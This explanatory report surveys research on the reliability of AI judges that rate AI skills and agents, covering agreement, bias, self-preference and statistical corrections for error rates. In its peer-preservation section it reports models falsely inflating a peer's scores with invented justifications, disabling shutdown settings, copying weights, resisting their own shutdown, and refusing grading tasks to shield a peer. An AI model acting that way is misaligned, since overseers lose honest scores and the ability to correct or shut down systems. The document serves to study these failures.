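*Cross-consistency* is how much different judges agree about the same case. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured both kinds of consistency for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They had GPT-4o mini answer 300 questions that asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions such as hiring decisions, and 56 questions about violence and other overt harms. Six judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave each answer a yes or no on six criteria. The researchers repeated the exercise with machine translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and with reworded versions of the advice.

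The main measure was *Krippendorff's alpha*, which resembles Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters. It corrects for chance agreement, which matters when most answers get the same label. For example, two judges who each randomly labeled 95% of answers safe would agree 90.5% of the time. A negative alpha means less agreement than chance would give.

| Criterion | Advice and decisions, English: alpha (raw agreement) | Violence and overt harm, English: alpha (raw agreement) |
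|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

The six judges agreed no better than chance on whether regulated advice was safe. One reason is that Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of this advice unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give it at all, while the other judges mostly accepted it. Rerunning the judges won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about policy. They agreed much better on whether an answer about violence contained a refusal, which is visible in the text.

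The judges disagreed just as much about the middle label. When they sorted the advice questions themselves into safe, "dual-use" and unsafe, Haiku labeled 14% of the questions dual-use and Google's Gemma 3 labeled 59%.

GPT-4o mini's labels for whether the advice was safe matched perfectly across all six languages, but apparently only because it gave every answer the same label, so the match is not evidence that it can tell safe advice from unsafe. Machine translation can also change an answer's meaning, which weakens the comparison between languages. The paper's cross-judge figures for advice in French and Farsi are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error. The study had no trusted human labels, so it measures disagreement but cannot show which judge was right.

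In Zhang's experiment, average kappa was 0.62 when only the prompt changed and 0.47 when the judge model changed as well. Agreement was even lower in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), where three judges assessed about 280,000 answers to benchmark questions and all three agreed on only about 22% of them. None of the judges was a leading model, and the smallest had 4 billion parameters, but small models are attractive to anyone who has to label a large registry cheaply.

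In practice, the criteria therefore include the choice of judge. If a marketplace replaces the model behind its scanner, its policy may change even though its published rules stay the same.

### Irrelevant cues and unfaithful reasons

Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that judges also respond to features unrelated to quality, such as the order and length of answers. Ulurmak and Kurban write that the preference for length is weaker in newer models, some of which now mark down padding, but that this varies between model families. They consider formatting perhaps the most underrated influence, since headings and bulleted lists can outweigh the substance. A chatbot's refusals are often formatted differently from its other answers, so a preference for one layout can distort a safety score. Judges may also favour models related to themselves.

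In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) measured how irrelevant information influences AI judges by adding invented claims about where an answer came from. Six judges chose the better of two factual explanations or two short stories, with 100 pairs of each kind. Sentences added after a pair of stories might claim that one was written in 2025 and the other in 1950. The researchers then swapped the claims and asked again, without changing the stories.

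Claude 3 Haiku picked the first story 71 percentage points more often when it had the recent date than when its rival did. Qwen3-235B favoured authors described as educated over those described as uneducated by 74 points. Calling a story human-written instead of machine-written gave it an advantage of up to 45 points, and the judges also tended to favour older authors. The effects differed greatly between judges. The date changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's choices by only 9 points on the stories. An author's supposed gender or ethnicity had small effects in no consistent direction.

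The judges' reasons seldom mentioned the added claim, on average in 10% of cases for factual explanations and 2% for stories. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the dates, which strongly affected its choices. Qwen3-235B sometimes cited a factor that had little effect. It mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for choosing a factual explanation, although ethnicity shifted those choices by only 3 points.

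Part of the date effect may be reasonable for factual explanations, because knowledge from 1950 can be out of date, but the effect is much harder to defend for stories. The judges were fairly old models and none of them was evaluating software, so the effects may differ in size for a skill scanner.

The prompt asked each judge to state its choice and then its reason. A language model writes text in order, so a judge that followed the prompt wrote its reason too late to affect its choice. If the prompt asked for the reason first, the reason could influence the choice, but it still might not be an honest account. Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models followed a hidden hint and then argued for the answer without mentioning the hint.

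A printed reason may therefore not be the cause of the label. Suppose a judge labels a skill suspicious because its instructions refer to a missing file. A developer who supplies the file may get the same label with a different reason. A better way to find the cause is to change one feature at a time and rerun the judge, as these researchers did. The printed reason is still useful because someone can check it, in this case by looking for the file.

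### Rejecting correct code

A skill scanner has to read code and decide whether it does what its description claims. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models on a similar job. They used more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty program, and the models had to judge whether a program met the written requirement without running it. Jin and Chen call the rejection of a correct program a false negative, but the equivalent error in labelling harmful systems is a false positive.

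The researchers tried three prompts. In the first they asked only for a yes or no, in the second they also asked for an explanation, and in the third they asked for a corrected program as well. The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
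| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Even with the simplest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. The fullest prompt made all five models stricter. With it, GPT-4o rejected four more faulty programs and 77 more correct ones. The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation and the fix, so the extra rejections probably didn't come from more careful written analysis. Asking for an explanation and a fix seems to have been enough to make the model report faults.

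Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons for 4,190 wrongful rejections. Nearly half were claims of an error in the program's logic, often without an example of an input that would make it fail. Another 14% were based on a requirement that the task didn't contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare. In a skill marketplace, a rater that invented a requirement would be rejecting a developer's skill for breaking an unpublished rule.

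Some explanations contradicted the verdicts they accompanied. Of GPT-4o's 61 contradictions, 93% were rejections with an explanation that read like approval. When Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself, it mostly accepted programs while describing their faults. Even when GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty program on HumanEval, it named the right type of fault only 59% of the time, although it almost always described the symptom correctly. GPT-4o itself made these comparisons, so the figures are approximate.

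Running the code reduced wrongful rejections. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on a set of tests. If the original passed and the fix either behaved the same or broke something, they overturned the rejection. Across the five models, the average wrongful rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while the acceptance of faulty programs rose slightly for most models. The improvement is partly due to the choice of tests, which included the benchmark's own. The correct programs were already known to pass those tests, and a marketplace has no such tests for a new skill.

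The marketplace could still borrow the idea. If a judge claims that a skill steals passwords, the marketplace can run the skill on an isolated computer with fake passwords and watch where they go. If the skill steals one, that would be far better evidence than the judge's written explanation. A test with no theft wouldn't prove the skill harmless, because malware can wait or detect that it is being tested.

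### Agreement with people

In an earlier study, *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), large models agreed less with human raters than with one another. Three small models answered 984 prompts likely to elicit harmful output. Pairs of students ranked the answers by harmfulness, and so did GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the large models scored 0.70 to 0.79 with one another but only 0.53 to 0.60 with the students. The large models also rated fewer answers harmful than the students did, so their agreement with one another may reflect shared leniency.

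The human rankings used as the standard were themselves not very reliable. On 85 prompts that experts also ranked, the students' agreement score was 0.66 with the experts and 0.67 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Several studies from 2026 found much closer agreement. *SecRespond* (2026) tests agents that respond to security breaches, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro as judges. On 60 checkpoints, the judges' average scores had a weighted kappa of 0.94 with a security expert's scores and were slightly stricter. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and there was only one expert, but this is still a very good result on a technical task. In *SkillForgeBench*, the judge matched human decisions 96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90 to 0.91. The judge's two runs disagreed with the human about as often as with each other.

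Judges and people agreed less on whether chatbots had behaved badly, but people also disagreed with each other. It makes little sense to expect near-perfect agreement from a judge on questions where careful people often differ. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, kappa was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between pairs of people. *Chain of Risk* reports 0.71 to 0.74 between judges and people on the unsafe label, on a sample of 80 examples, and the judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other.

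Stronger models seem to account for some of the improvement. When Weng and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is much more powerful than their other judges, harmless rewording caused no more flips than rerunning the same prompt. Still, about 31% of the flips were in clear cases. But many marketplaces will use cheaper models. ClawHub's records from February 2026 show it using gpt-5-mini.

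How closely an AI rater agrees with humans depends on the question as well as the model. *TimeSage-EV* (2026) compared one judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with human annotators on 300 pieces of data analysis. Agreement (kappa) was 0.88 on whether an analysis covered the required points and 0.92 on whether its claims were faithful, but only 0.67 on its quality, a more subjective criterion. The lower agreement on quality is another reason to base labels on observable criteria.

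## Whether AI raters favour themselves, their relatives or their peers

An AI judge can agree well with people on average and still favour particular systems. It may score its own output too highly, which researchers call *self-preference*, or do the same for models from its own developer. It may also protect another AI system that a negative label would shut down, which is one form of *peer-preservation*. Any of these would be a serious fault in a rater with the power to block, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

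### Votes a judge has not earned

Self-preference can be tested by showing a judge pairs of answers, one of them its own, and comparing how often it picks its own with how often its own is actually better. The comparison is needed because a strong model should win most of these pairs. If a judge's answers are better on 70 of 100 questions and it picks them 77 times, its bias is 7 percentage points.

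Even the 7 is a net figure. The judge may have picked its own answer on 65 of the 70 questions where it was better and on 12 of the 30 where it was worse, giving itself 12 votes it hadn't earned and denying itself 5 that it had. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write this as

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

Acc is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better. ILSP, or illegitimate self-preference, is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and LSP, or legitimate self-preference, is how often it does so when that answer is better. In the example, ILSP is 12 out of 30, or 40%.

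Earlier researchers treated ILSP as the harmful part of the bias. Roytburg and colleagues argue that it can still mislead, because a judge does badly mostly on questions it finds hard. A judge that couldn't answer a question may also fail to recognise a good answer, and may pick its own bad one by guessing. They control for this by replacing the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. If the judge in the example also picked the other model's bad answers 36% of the time, only 4 of its 40 percentage points could be due to authorship.

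They reran four earlier experiments with this control, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant, and 44% showed either no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. The table gives some of the individual results.

| Judge | Task | Picked its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
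|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Coding | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The 10.4% average is not a reliable guide for a marketplace that uses one of the judges at the top of the table. Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference, and asking judges to reason before deciding reduced it in some cases and increased it in others. GPT-4, however, rated its own weak summaries more harshly than other models' weak summaries. These models are all fairly old, and newer ones need to be tested separately.

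With the control applied, many judges show little sign of favouritism but still make errors. Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no self-preference, yet it preferred the worse answer more than a third of the time. A wrong label harms a skill's developer just as much if the judge would have been equally wrong about anyone else's skill. But the remedy depends on whether the judge is biased or guessing, because hiding authorship will not make a guessing judge more accurate.

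### Comparing answers of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) compared only answers of about the same quality. Twenty models answered 100 general questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal.

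Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equally good ones. It saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model picked the same answer both times. For a baseline, the researchers took pairs of equally good answers by two other models, designated one answer in each pair, and measured how often the judging model picked it. The self-preference score is the difference between this baseline rate and the rate at which the model picked its own answers.

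Of the twenty models, eight favoured themselves, nine were biased against themselves, and three showed no reliable bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. The average bias across all twenty was less than 2 points in their own favour, so the common claim that AI judges prefer themselves is a poor guide to any particular judge.

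A judge can also score near zero because its choices depend on the order of the answers rather than their quality. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.1 points, but when it compared other models' answers, it picked the same answer in both orders only about 1.4% of the time.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the margin within which two answers counted as equal. This disagreement weakens the measurements, but it probably doesn't change the overall picture, because Yang and colleagues reached the same main conclusions with margins from 0 to 0.75.

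The other weakness is in the baseline. Yang and colleagues intend it to cancel out a judge's general preferences, such as a liking for long answers, but their formula doesn't seem to do this. It counts every pair of third-party answers twice, with each answer as the designated one in turn, so the result depends on how often the judge makes a firm choice, not on what kind of answer it prefers. A judge that writes long answers and likes long answers would still get a high self-preference score. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a general preference for a style that the judge also uses.

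Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by having the judge compare two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of scoring each answer separately. The answer that won most of these five comparisons won overall. This reduced the bias of the strongly biased models by 31.5% on average. A reduction of that size would still leave LongCat-Flash-Chat favouring itself by about 21 points.

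Both papers compare pairs of answers, mostly to ordinary questions, whereas a skill scanner labels one package at a time. Self-preference could still affect a marketplace if a developer used Gemini to write a skill and a scanner running on Gemini checked it. An attacker could write the skill with several models and submit the version that the scanner rates most favourably. It is unclear how much this would help, since a model's preference for a writing style may have little effect on whether it detects a password stealer.

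### Models from the same developer

A judge may also be lenient towards models from its own family. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) contains a possible case, from tests of chatbots in English and Hausa, a major West African language. Said and Sani sent 480 harmful requests, on topics such as local fraud schemes and homemade guns, to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the answers were safe, and GPT-4o independently judged a random sample of 150.

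| Rated model | Safe according to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.0% | 18.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40.0% | 40.0% |

Claude is a neutral case. If Gemini 2.5 Flash were simply the more lenient judge, it should have rated Claude more favourably too. Subtracting the gap for Claude (40 − 40 = 0) from the gap for Gemini 3 Pro (26 − 18 = 8) leaves 8 points, which Said and Sani attribute to "kinship bias".

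Eight points is a very small difference for a sample of this size. The percentages fit 50 answers per model, in which case the judges passed 13 and 9 of Gemini 3 Pro's answers. If they disagreed about only four answers, two equally lenient judges would have all four disagreements fall on the same side by chance one time in eight. Any further disagreements would make the result weaker. Said and Sani had 480 answers from Gemini 3 Pro, and running GPT-4o on all of them would have been a far better test. They also give no comparison for GPT-5.1, which would show whether GPT-4o favours its own relative.

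Comparing two judges also cannot show which is right. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have been too lenient with Gemini 3 Pro, or GPT-4o may have been too strict. Said and Sani compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with two human experts on 270 answers. It missed 26 violations and raised 10 false alarms, so it was too lenient more often than too strict. But these figures combine all three chatbots, so they don't show whether it was more lenient with Gemini 3 Pro than with the others.

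If the gap is real, it could come from shared training rather than from one model recognising another. A developer trains its models towards the same idea of an acceptable answer, so a judge will tend to approve answers from the developer's other models. Said and Sani suggest that the Gemini judge classified ambiguous failures as refusals, which fits this explanation, since it would make the same mistake without knowing which model wrote the answer.

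Both judges placed Gemini 3 Pro well below Claude, so the ranking doesn't depend on which judge is used. Whether a model passes a fixed threshold could, however, depend on the judge. If a company blocked every model with fewer than 20% safe answers, Gemini 3 Pro would pass with the Gemini judge and fail with GPT-4o. Anyone relying on the ratings can avoid this problem by choosing a judge from a different developer than the rated system, as long as the judge's developer isn't a direct competitor with a reason to train its judge to be harsh.

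### When a bad score shuts down another AI

In the experiments so far, the losing model faced no consequences. Potter and colleagues added one in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), the study that the OECD's monitor labelled a hazard. The supplement to their follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, explains the set-up in detail.

The model under test works as an agent for a fictional company called OpenBrain, which asks it to evaluate another agent. A spreadsheet contains 20 of the other agent's answers to questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The company's policy is to shut down any agent whose average score is below 80%. The answers fall below this threshold, so an honest rater has to give a failing score. Each answer is worth 5 points, so a peer with 15 correct answers would reach 80% if the rater accepted one wrong answer. In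 another version, the model grades the peer's financial results from A to C, and a C leads to shutdown.

Nobody asks the model to protect its peer. It only finds a note in its memory about 47 rounds of games in which the two agents could cooperate or act selfishly. The researchers varied the note so that the peer had a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. They also ran a control in which the company's policy didn't mention shutdown at all, and measured the effect as

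share of inflated scores with the shutdown policy − share of inflated scores without it

The subtraction removes marking mistakes that the rater would make whatever the consequence. GPT-4.1 mini extracted the scores from the models' reports, so the study's results depend partly on an AI model's accuracy.

All eight models in the original study, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, protected their peers in some way. They protected even peers with a bad record, but protected cooperative ones more often. In other scenarios, models disabled shutdown settings, behaved differently when they expected no monitoring, or copied a peer's weights to another server. The study's highest rate, 99%, covers peer-preservation in general, not the share of ratings that a model inflated.

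The models also differed in how openly they protected their peers. According to Fortune (2026), Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers correct, and mentioned in its reasoning that this would lift the peer above the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused tasks that would lead to the shutdown, calling them unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeals process first. In some runs it tried to persuade the user not to go ahead with the shutdown.

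An open refusal is much easier for an operator to deal with than a false score. The refusal shows that no evaluation took place, so a person or another rater can take over. A false score with a technical explanation looks like a normal result until someone checks the answers. Haiku's argument has some merit, since a shutdown based on one automated score should be open to appeal. But whoever hears the appeal needs an honest score, and a rater that withholds it has in effect decided the appeal itself.

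### Loyalty to AI, or reluctance to do harm

An independent replication of the "peer-preservation" study with five of the models confirmed that they inflated scores and took other protective actions, and that they mostly did more for peers with a better record. The replication also tested four models with a human employee in place of the AI peer, who would lose their job after a low score. Across these models, protection did not differ significantly between the AI peer and the human, so the test did not show the special loyalty among AI systems that the name "peer-preservation" suggests.

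A general reluctance to harm a colleague is therefore a more likely explanation than loyalty to other AIs. Human supervisors may also be tempted to round a score up when someone's job depends on it. But the test cannot rule out a smaller difference. With 50 runs per condition, as in the replication, a 15-point gap between humans and AIs could easily go unnoticed.

The replication also found that the rates were unstable. For Gemini 3 Flash, some differed by more than 20 points from the original ones. The original researchers then reran that model with unchanged code and got results different from their published figures. Google may have changed the model behind the service. If so, a marketplace that tested its rater for partiality in spring could not rely on the result in autumn. Among Qwen 3.5 models of different sizes, the smaller ones generally showed more peer-preservation.

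A separate experiment, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, suggests that the behaviour is not universal. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (2026), Rundong Yang tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 on shutdown decisions. The models evaluated themselves, evaluated themselves after learning about a peer, or evaluated the peer. They fell into three groups: those that acted to prevent the shutdown, those that refused the task on ethical grounds, and those that complied fully.

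Learning about a peer also made some models protect themselves more. GPT-4o resisted its own shutdown in 1% of cases without a peer and 43% with one, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 2% to 83%. These percentages describe self-evaluation and don't show how often a model would inflate a peer's score. They are still a practical reason for a company not to let an agent take part in its own review.

### What partiality does to a blocking rule

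A judge that rates related models leniently, or avoids ratings that would cause a shutdown, will produce false negatives, so harmful systems stay available. A judge that gives lower scores to output like its own, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the April study, could produce false positives for developers who build with that model.

The danger from peer-preservation depends on how closely a rater's situation resembles the OpenBrain experiments. A skill scanner reads a package from a stranger, has no history with it, and usually returns a label rather than blocking the package itself. A guardian agent is a much closer match because it may work beside the same agents for months and may have the power to isolate or stop them. The researchers warned that AI agents might become reluctant to report failures or recommend shutdowns, according to another Fortune article (2026).

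Relying parties also need a rule for when a rater refuses to judge. If it refuses to rate a skill, the skill should stay "untested" until another rater or a person has looked at it, just as it would after an unreadable reply. A refusal is more urgent when a guardian declines to judge an agent in the middle of a suspicious payment, and the sensible default is to hold the payment while a person decides.

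### Hiding the identity and the consequence

The usual remedy for biased examiners is *blind rating*, in which the rater doesn't learn whose work it is marking. For AI raters, blind rating could also mean hiding the consequences of a bad score, which addresses a different problem.

Removing names is easy and prevents the bias that a claim about an answer's author can cause. But the judges in the April study saw only "Response A" and "Response B", and 17 of the 20 still showed a significant bias for or against their own answers, so the cue must have been in the text. Removing names would help just as little when a judge and its sibling share the same idea of an acceptable answer.

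A marketplace could also have another model paraphrase the text before the rater sees it. Mahbub and Feng, whose study was one of the four that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, studied self-preference by disguising an answer's style with synonyms and paraphrases. Paraphrasing might be reasonable for chat answers, but it is a bad idea for skills because the exact wording of an instruction can be what makes it malicious. A paraphrase could also remove a hidden prompt injection before the scanner reads it.

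Hiding identity can also remove useful evidence about the operator. One compromise is to rate the skill's code and instructions without names, then consider the operator's record in a separate step. The marketplace can attach the name and version to the finished label.

Hiding the consequence from the rater has better support. Potter and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing this, because the rater in the control condition marks the same answers without hearing about a shutdown. They measured score inflation as the difference between the two conditions, so wherever they found inflation, leaving out the shutdown policy produced fewer inflated scores. The effect of the trust scores also suggests leaving out the history between the two agents when the task doesn't require it.

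A rater that isn't told the consequence of its rating can't require stronger evidence for a block than for a warning, but the relying party can, by setting a stricter cut-off for blocking. The rater then judges only whether the skill sends passwords to an outside server, and a fixed program compares the answer with the cut-off.

For a guardian agent, this means that one model describes and scores what the watched agent is doing, while ordinary software applies the company's rule and stops the agent if necessary. The scoring model doesn't need a shutdown tool. This fits Microsoft's principle of keeping controls outside the model, but it makes the system somewhat less flexible in situations the company didn't foresee.

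Concealment is also hard to maintain when the rater can investigate. In 16 runs of the follow-up experiments by Potter's group, agents with access to a real file system inspected a fake file of model weights and found that it was almost entirely zeros. In two of those runs, the agent also found the script that was faking the file's size. A rater that can search the web could similarly look up a marketplace's published blocking policy. One that receives only the skill and a rubric has much less information, although it may guess that a "malicious" label leads to a block.

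A marketplace can test blind rating by sending its rater the same cases with and without the developer's name, and with and without a sentence about blocking. If the labels change, the rater is responding to something other than the skill. The marketplace should include cases near the cut-off and repeat the test whenever the model behind the rater changes. Identical labels would show that these details have no effect, but the rater could still favour a familiar style, so the marketplace also needs cases from several model families, each with a trusted answer.

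## Measuring a rater's error rate

Testing a rater against a reference standard gives two figures. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful systems that the rater flags. *Specificity* is the share of harmless systems that it clears, so the false positive rate is one minus the specificity. Readers need both because overall accuracy can be misleading. If 4% of a marketplace's skills are harmful, a rater that clears every skill is 96% accurate but catches none of the harmful ones.

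### From 80 flags to 32

Suppose a rater labels 1,000 skills and flags 80 of them as harmful. In an earlier test it caught 85% of harmful skills and cleared 95% of harmless ones. The marketplace shouldn't conclude that 8% of its skills are harmful, because the rater raises false alarms and misses some harmful skills. The flagged rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

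Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.80 = 3.75%. The 1,000 skills then divide up roughly like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 48 | 80 |
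| Cleared | 6 | 914 | 920 |
| Total | 38 | 962 | 1,000 |

The rater's precision is only 40%, even though it clears 95% of harmless skills.

The formula can also give an impossible answer. With a specificity of 95%, a rater should flag about 50 of every 1,000 harmless skills. If it flagged only 30 of 1,000 skills in total, the formula would give a true rate of −2.5%, which probably means that the rater's specificity is higher in use than in the test.

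The formula can't correct the results of a rater that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, with an LLM judge built into its quality checks. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the automatic gate passed every conversation. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate didn't use these notes because it responded only to crashes and failed fixed checks. A test should therefore measure the final label that triggers the action, as well as the judge's opinion.

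### How precision falls with the base rate

The table applies the same rater to 1,000 skills at different base rates.

| Harmful skills | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 425 | 25 | 94% |
| 10% | 85 | 45 | 65% |
| 3.75% | 32 | 48 | 40% |
| 1% | 8.5 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |

As harmful skills become rarer, the number of correct flags falls toward zero while the number of wrong flags stays at about 50. A vendor that tests its rater on equal numbers of harmful and harmless skills can truthfully report 94% precision, but most of the rater's flags will be wrong in a marketplace with few harmful skills.

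*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) looked at eleven evaluations of detectors that search records of an agent's actions for signs that an attacker has taken it over. Among the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal cases, the share of attacks or anomalies ranged from 16% to 86%, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

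AlignmentCheck is a published prompt that asks an LLM whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Running on Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17% of harmless ones from the AgentDojo benchmark. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, only about 10% of its flags would be correct. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the false positive rate fell to about 4%. At the same hijacking rate, 32% of flags would then be correct, which is still about two wrong flags for each correct one.

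*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) found the same problem with LLM judges that look for hidden agendas in chatbots' answers, and using more capable judges did not solve it.

Checking fewer cases can improve precision if attacks make up a larger share of them. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting some checks to high-value decisions, where that share is higher. A marketplace could similarly use a rater that raises many false alarms only on skills that ask for passwords or payment access. It would then need another way to catch harmful skills that ask for neither.

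### What a small test can show

A vendor might report that its rater raised no false alarms on 60 harmless skills. If the real false positive rate is *f*, the chance of a perfect score on *n* independent cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *f* is about 3 ÷ *n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. For 60 cases, *f* is about 5%. The rater in the example, with its 48 wrong flags, would get a perfect score on this test about one time in twenty. Showing that the rate is probably below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.

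The corrected rate of 3.75% is uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval based on this variance:

variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here *p* is the fraction of the *n* rated systems that were flagged, π is the corrected true rate, and Se and Sp are the rater's sensitivity and specificity. The test contained *m*₀ harmless cases and *m*₁ harmful ones. Rating more systems shrinks only the first term, while the other two depend on the size of the test.

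Suppose the example's rater was tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless skills. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95% interval for the true rate is 0 to 8.6%, so the marketplace can't rule out that almost every flag is wrong. With 1,000 harmless skills instead of 100, the interval narrows to between 1.2% and 6.6%. Harmless cases matter most because harmful skills are rare. For this rater, their allocation rule gives between six and seven harmless test cases for each harmful one.

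Another way to get an interval is to resample the data many times and repeat the correction each time. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models, resamples both the audit results and the human-labelled cases, so its interval also reflects uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

### Error rates known only within bounds

Human labels are expensive, so a marketplace may know its rater's error rates only roughly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes *constrained maximum likelihood estimation* for this situation. The method combines a small set of cases that both people and the rater have labelled with a much larger set that only the rater has labelled.

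The Rogan-Gladen correction estimates the error rates first and then plugs them into the formula as if they were exact. Shen and colleagues instead look for the true rate π, sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f* that together make all the observed labels most probable. They maximise

n₁₁ log(πs) + n₁₀ log(π(1 − s)) + n₀₁ log((1 − π)f) + n₀₀ log((1 − π)(1 − f)) + N₁ log(πs + (1 − π)f) + N₀ log(1 − πs − (1 − π)f)

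The first four counts come from the cases that people checked: *n*₁₁ harmful and flagged, *n*₁₀ harmful and cleared, *n*₀₁ harmless and flagged, and *n*₀₀ harmless and cleared. Among the unchecked cases, *N*₁ were flagged and *N*₀ were cleared (80 and 920 in the example).

The constraint keeps *s* and *f* each within a range calculated from the human-checked cases. Shen and colleagues use 75% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 75% probability if every value was equally likely beforehand. For example, if the rater wrongly flagged 3 of 60 harmless skills, *f* must lie between about 3% and 10%. The range narrows as people check more cases.

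The researchers tested the method on comments that a small language model had classified as toxic or not, and on possibly unsafe answers from a chatbot. It reduced the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value, by up to about 9% compared with other methods. A version that estimated the judge's error rates separately for its more and less confident judgments reduced it by up to about 30%. Taking square roots, the typical error fell by at most about 5% and 16%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels, which is when a marketplace would most need the method.

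If the true error rates lie outside the bounds, the method's estimate is biased, and collecting more data under the same bounds doesn't remove the bias. The researchers' analysis of fixed error rates shows that mistakes about the false positive rate matter most when harmful cases are rare. At a base rate of 3.75%, a one-point mistake in the false positive rate biases the estimate about 26 times as much as a one-point mistake in sensitivity. The method also handles only two classes, so a marketplace with a "suspicious" label would have to count it as either harmful or not harmful.

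### When people dispute the trusted answers

All these calculations treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure, but people often disagree when they rate agents. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict unethical behaviour from an agent's earlier actions. Its human annotators' severity ratings had an average Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.47.

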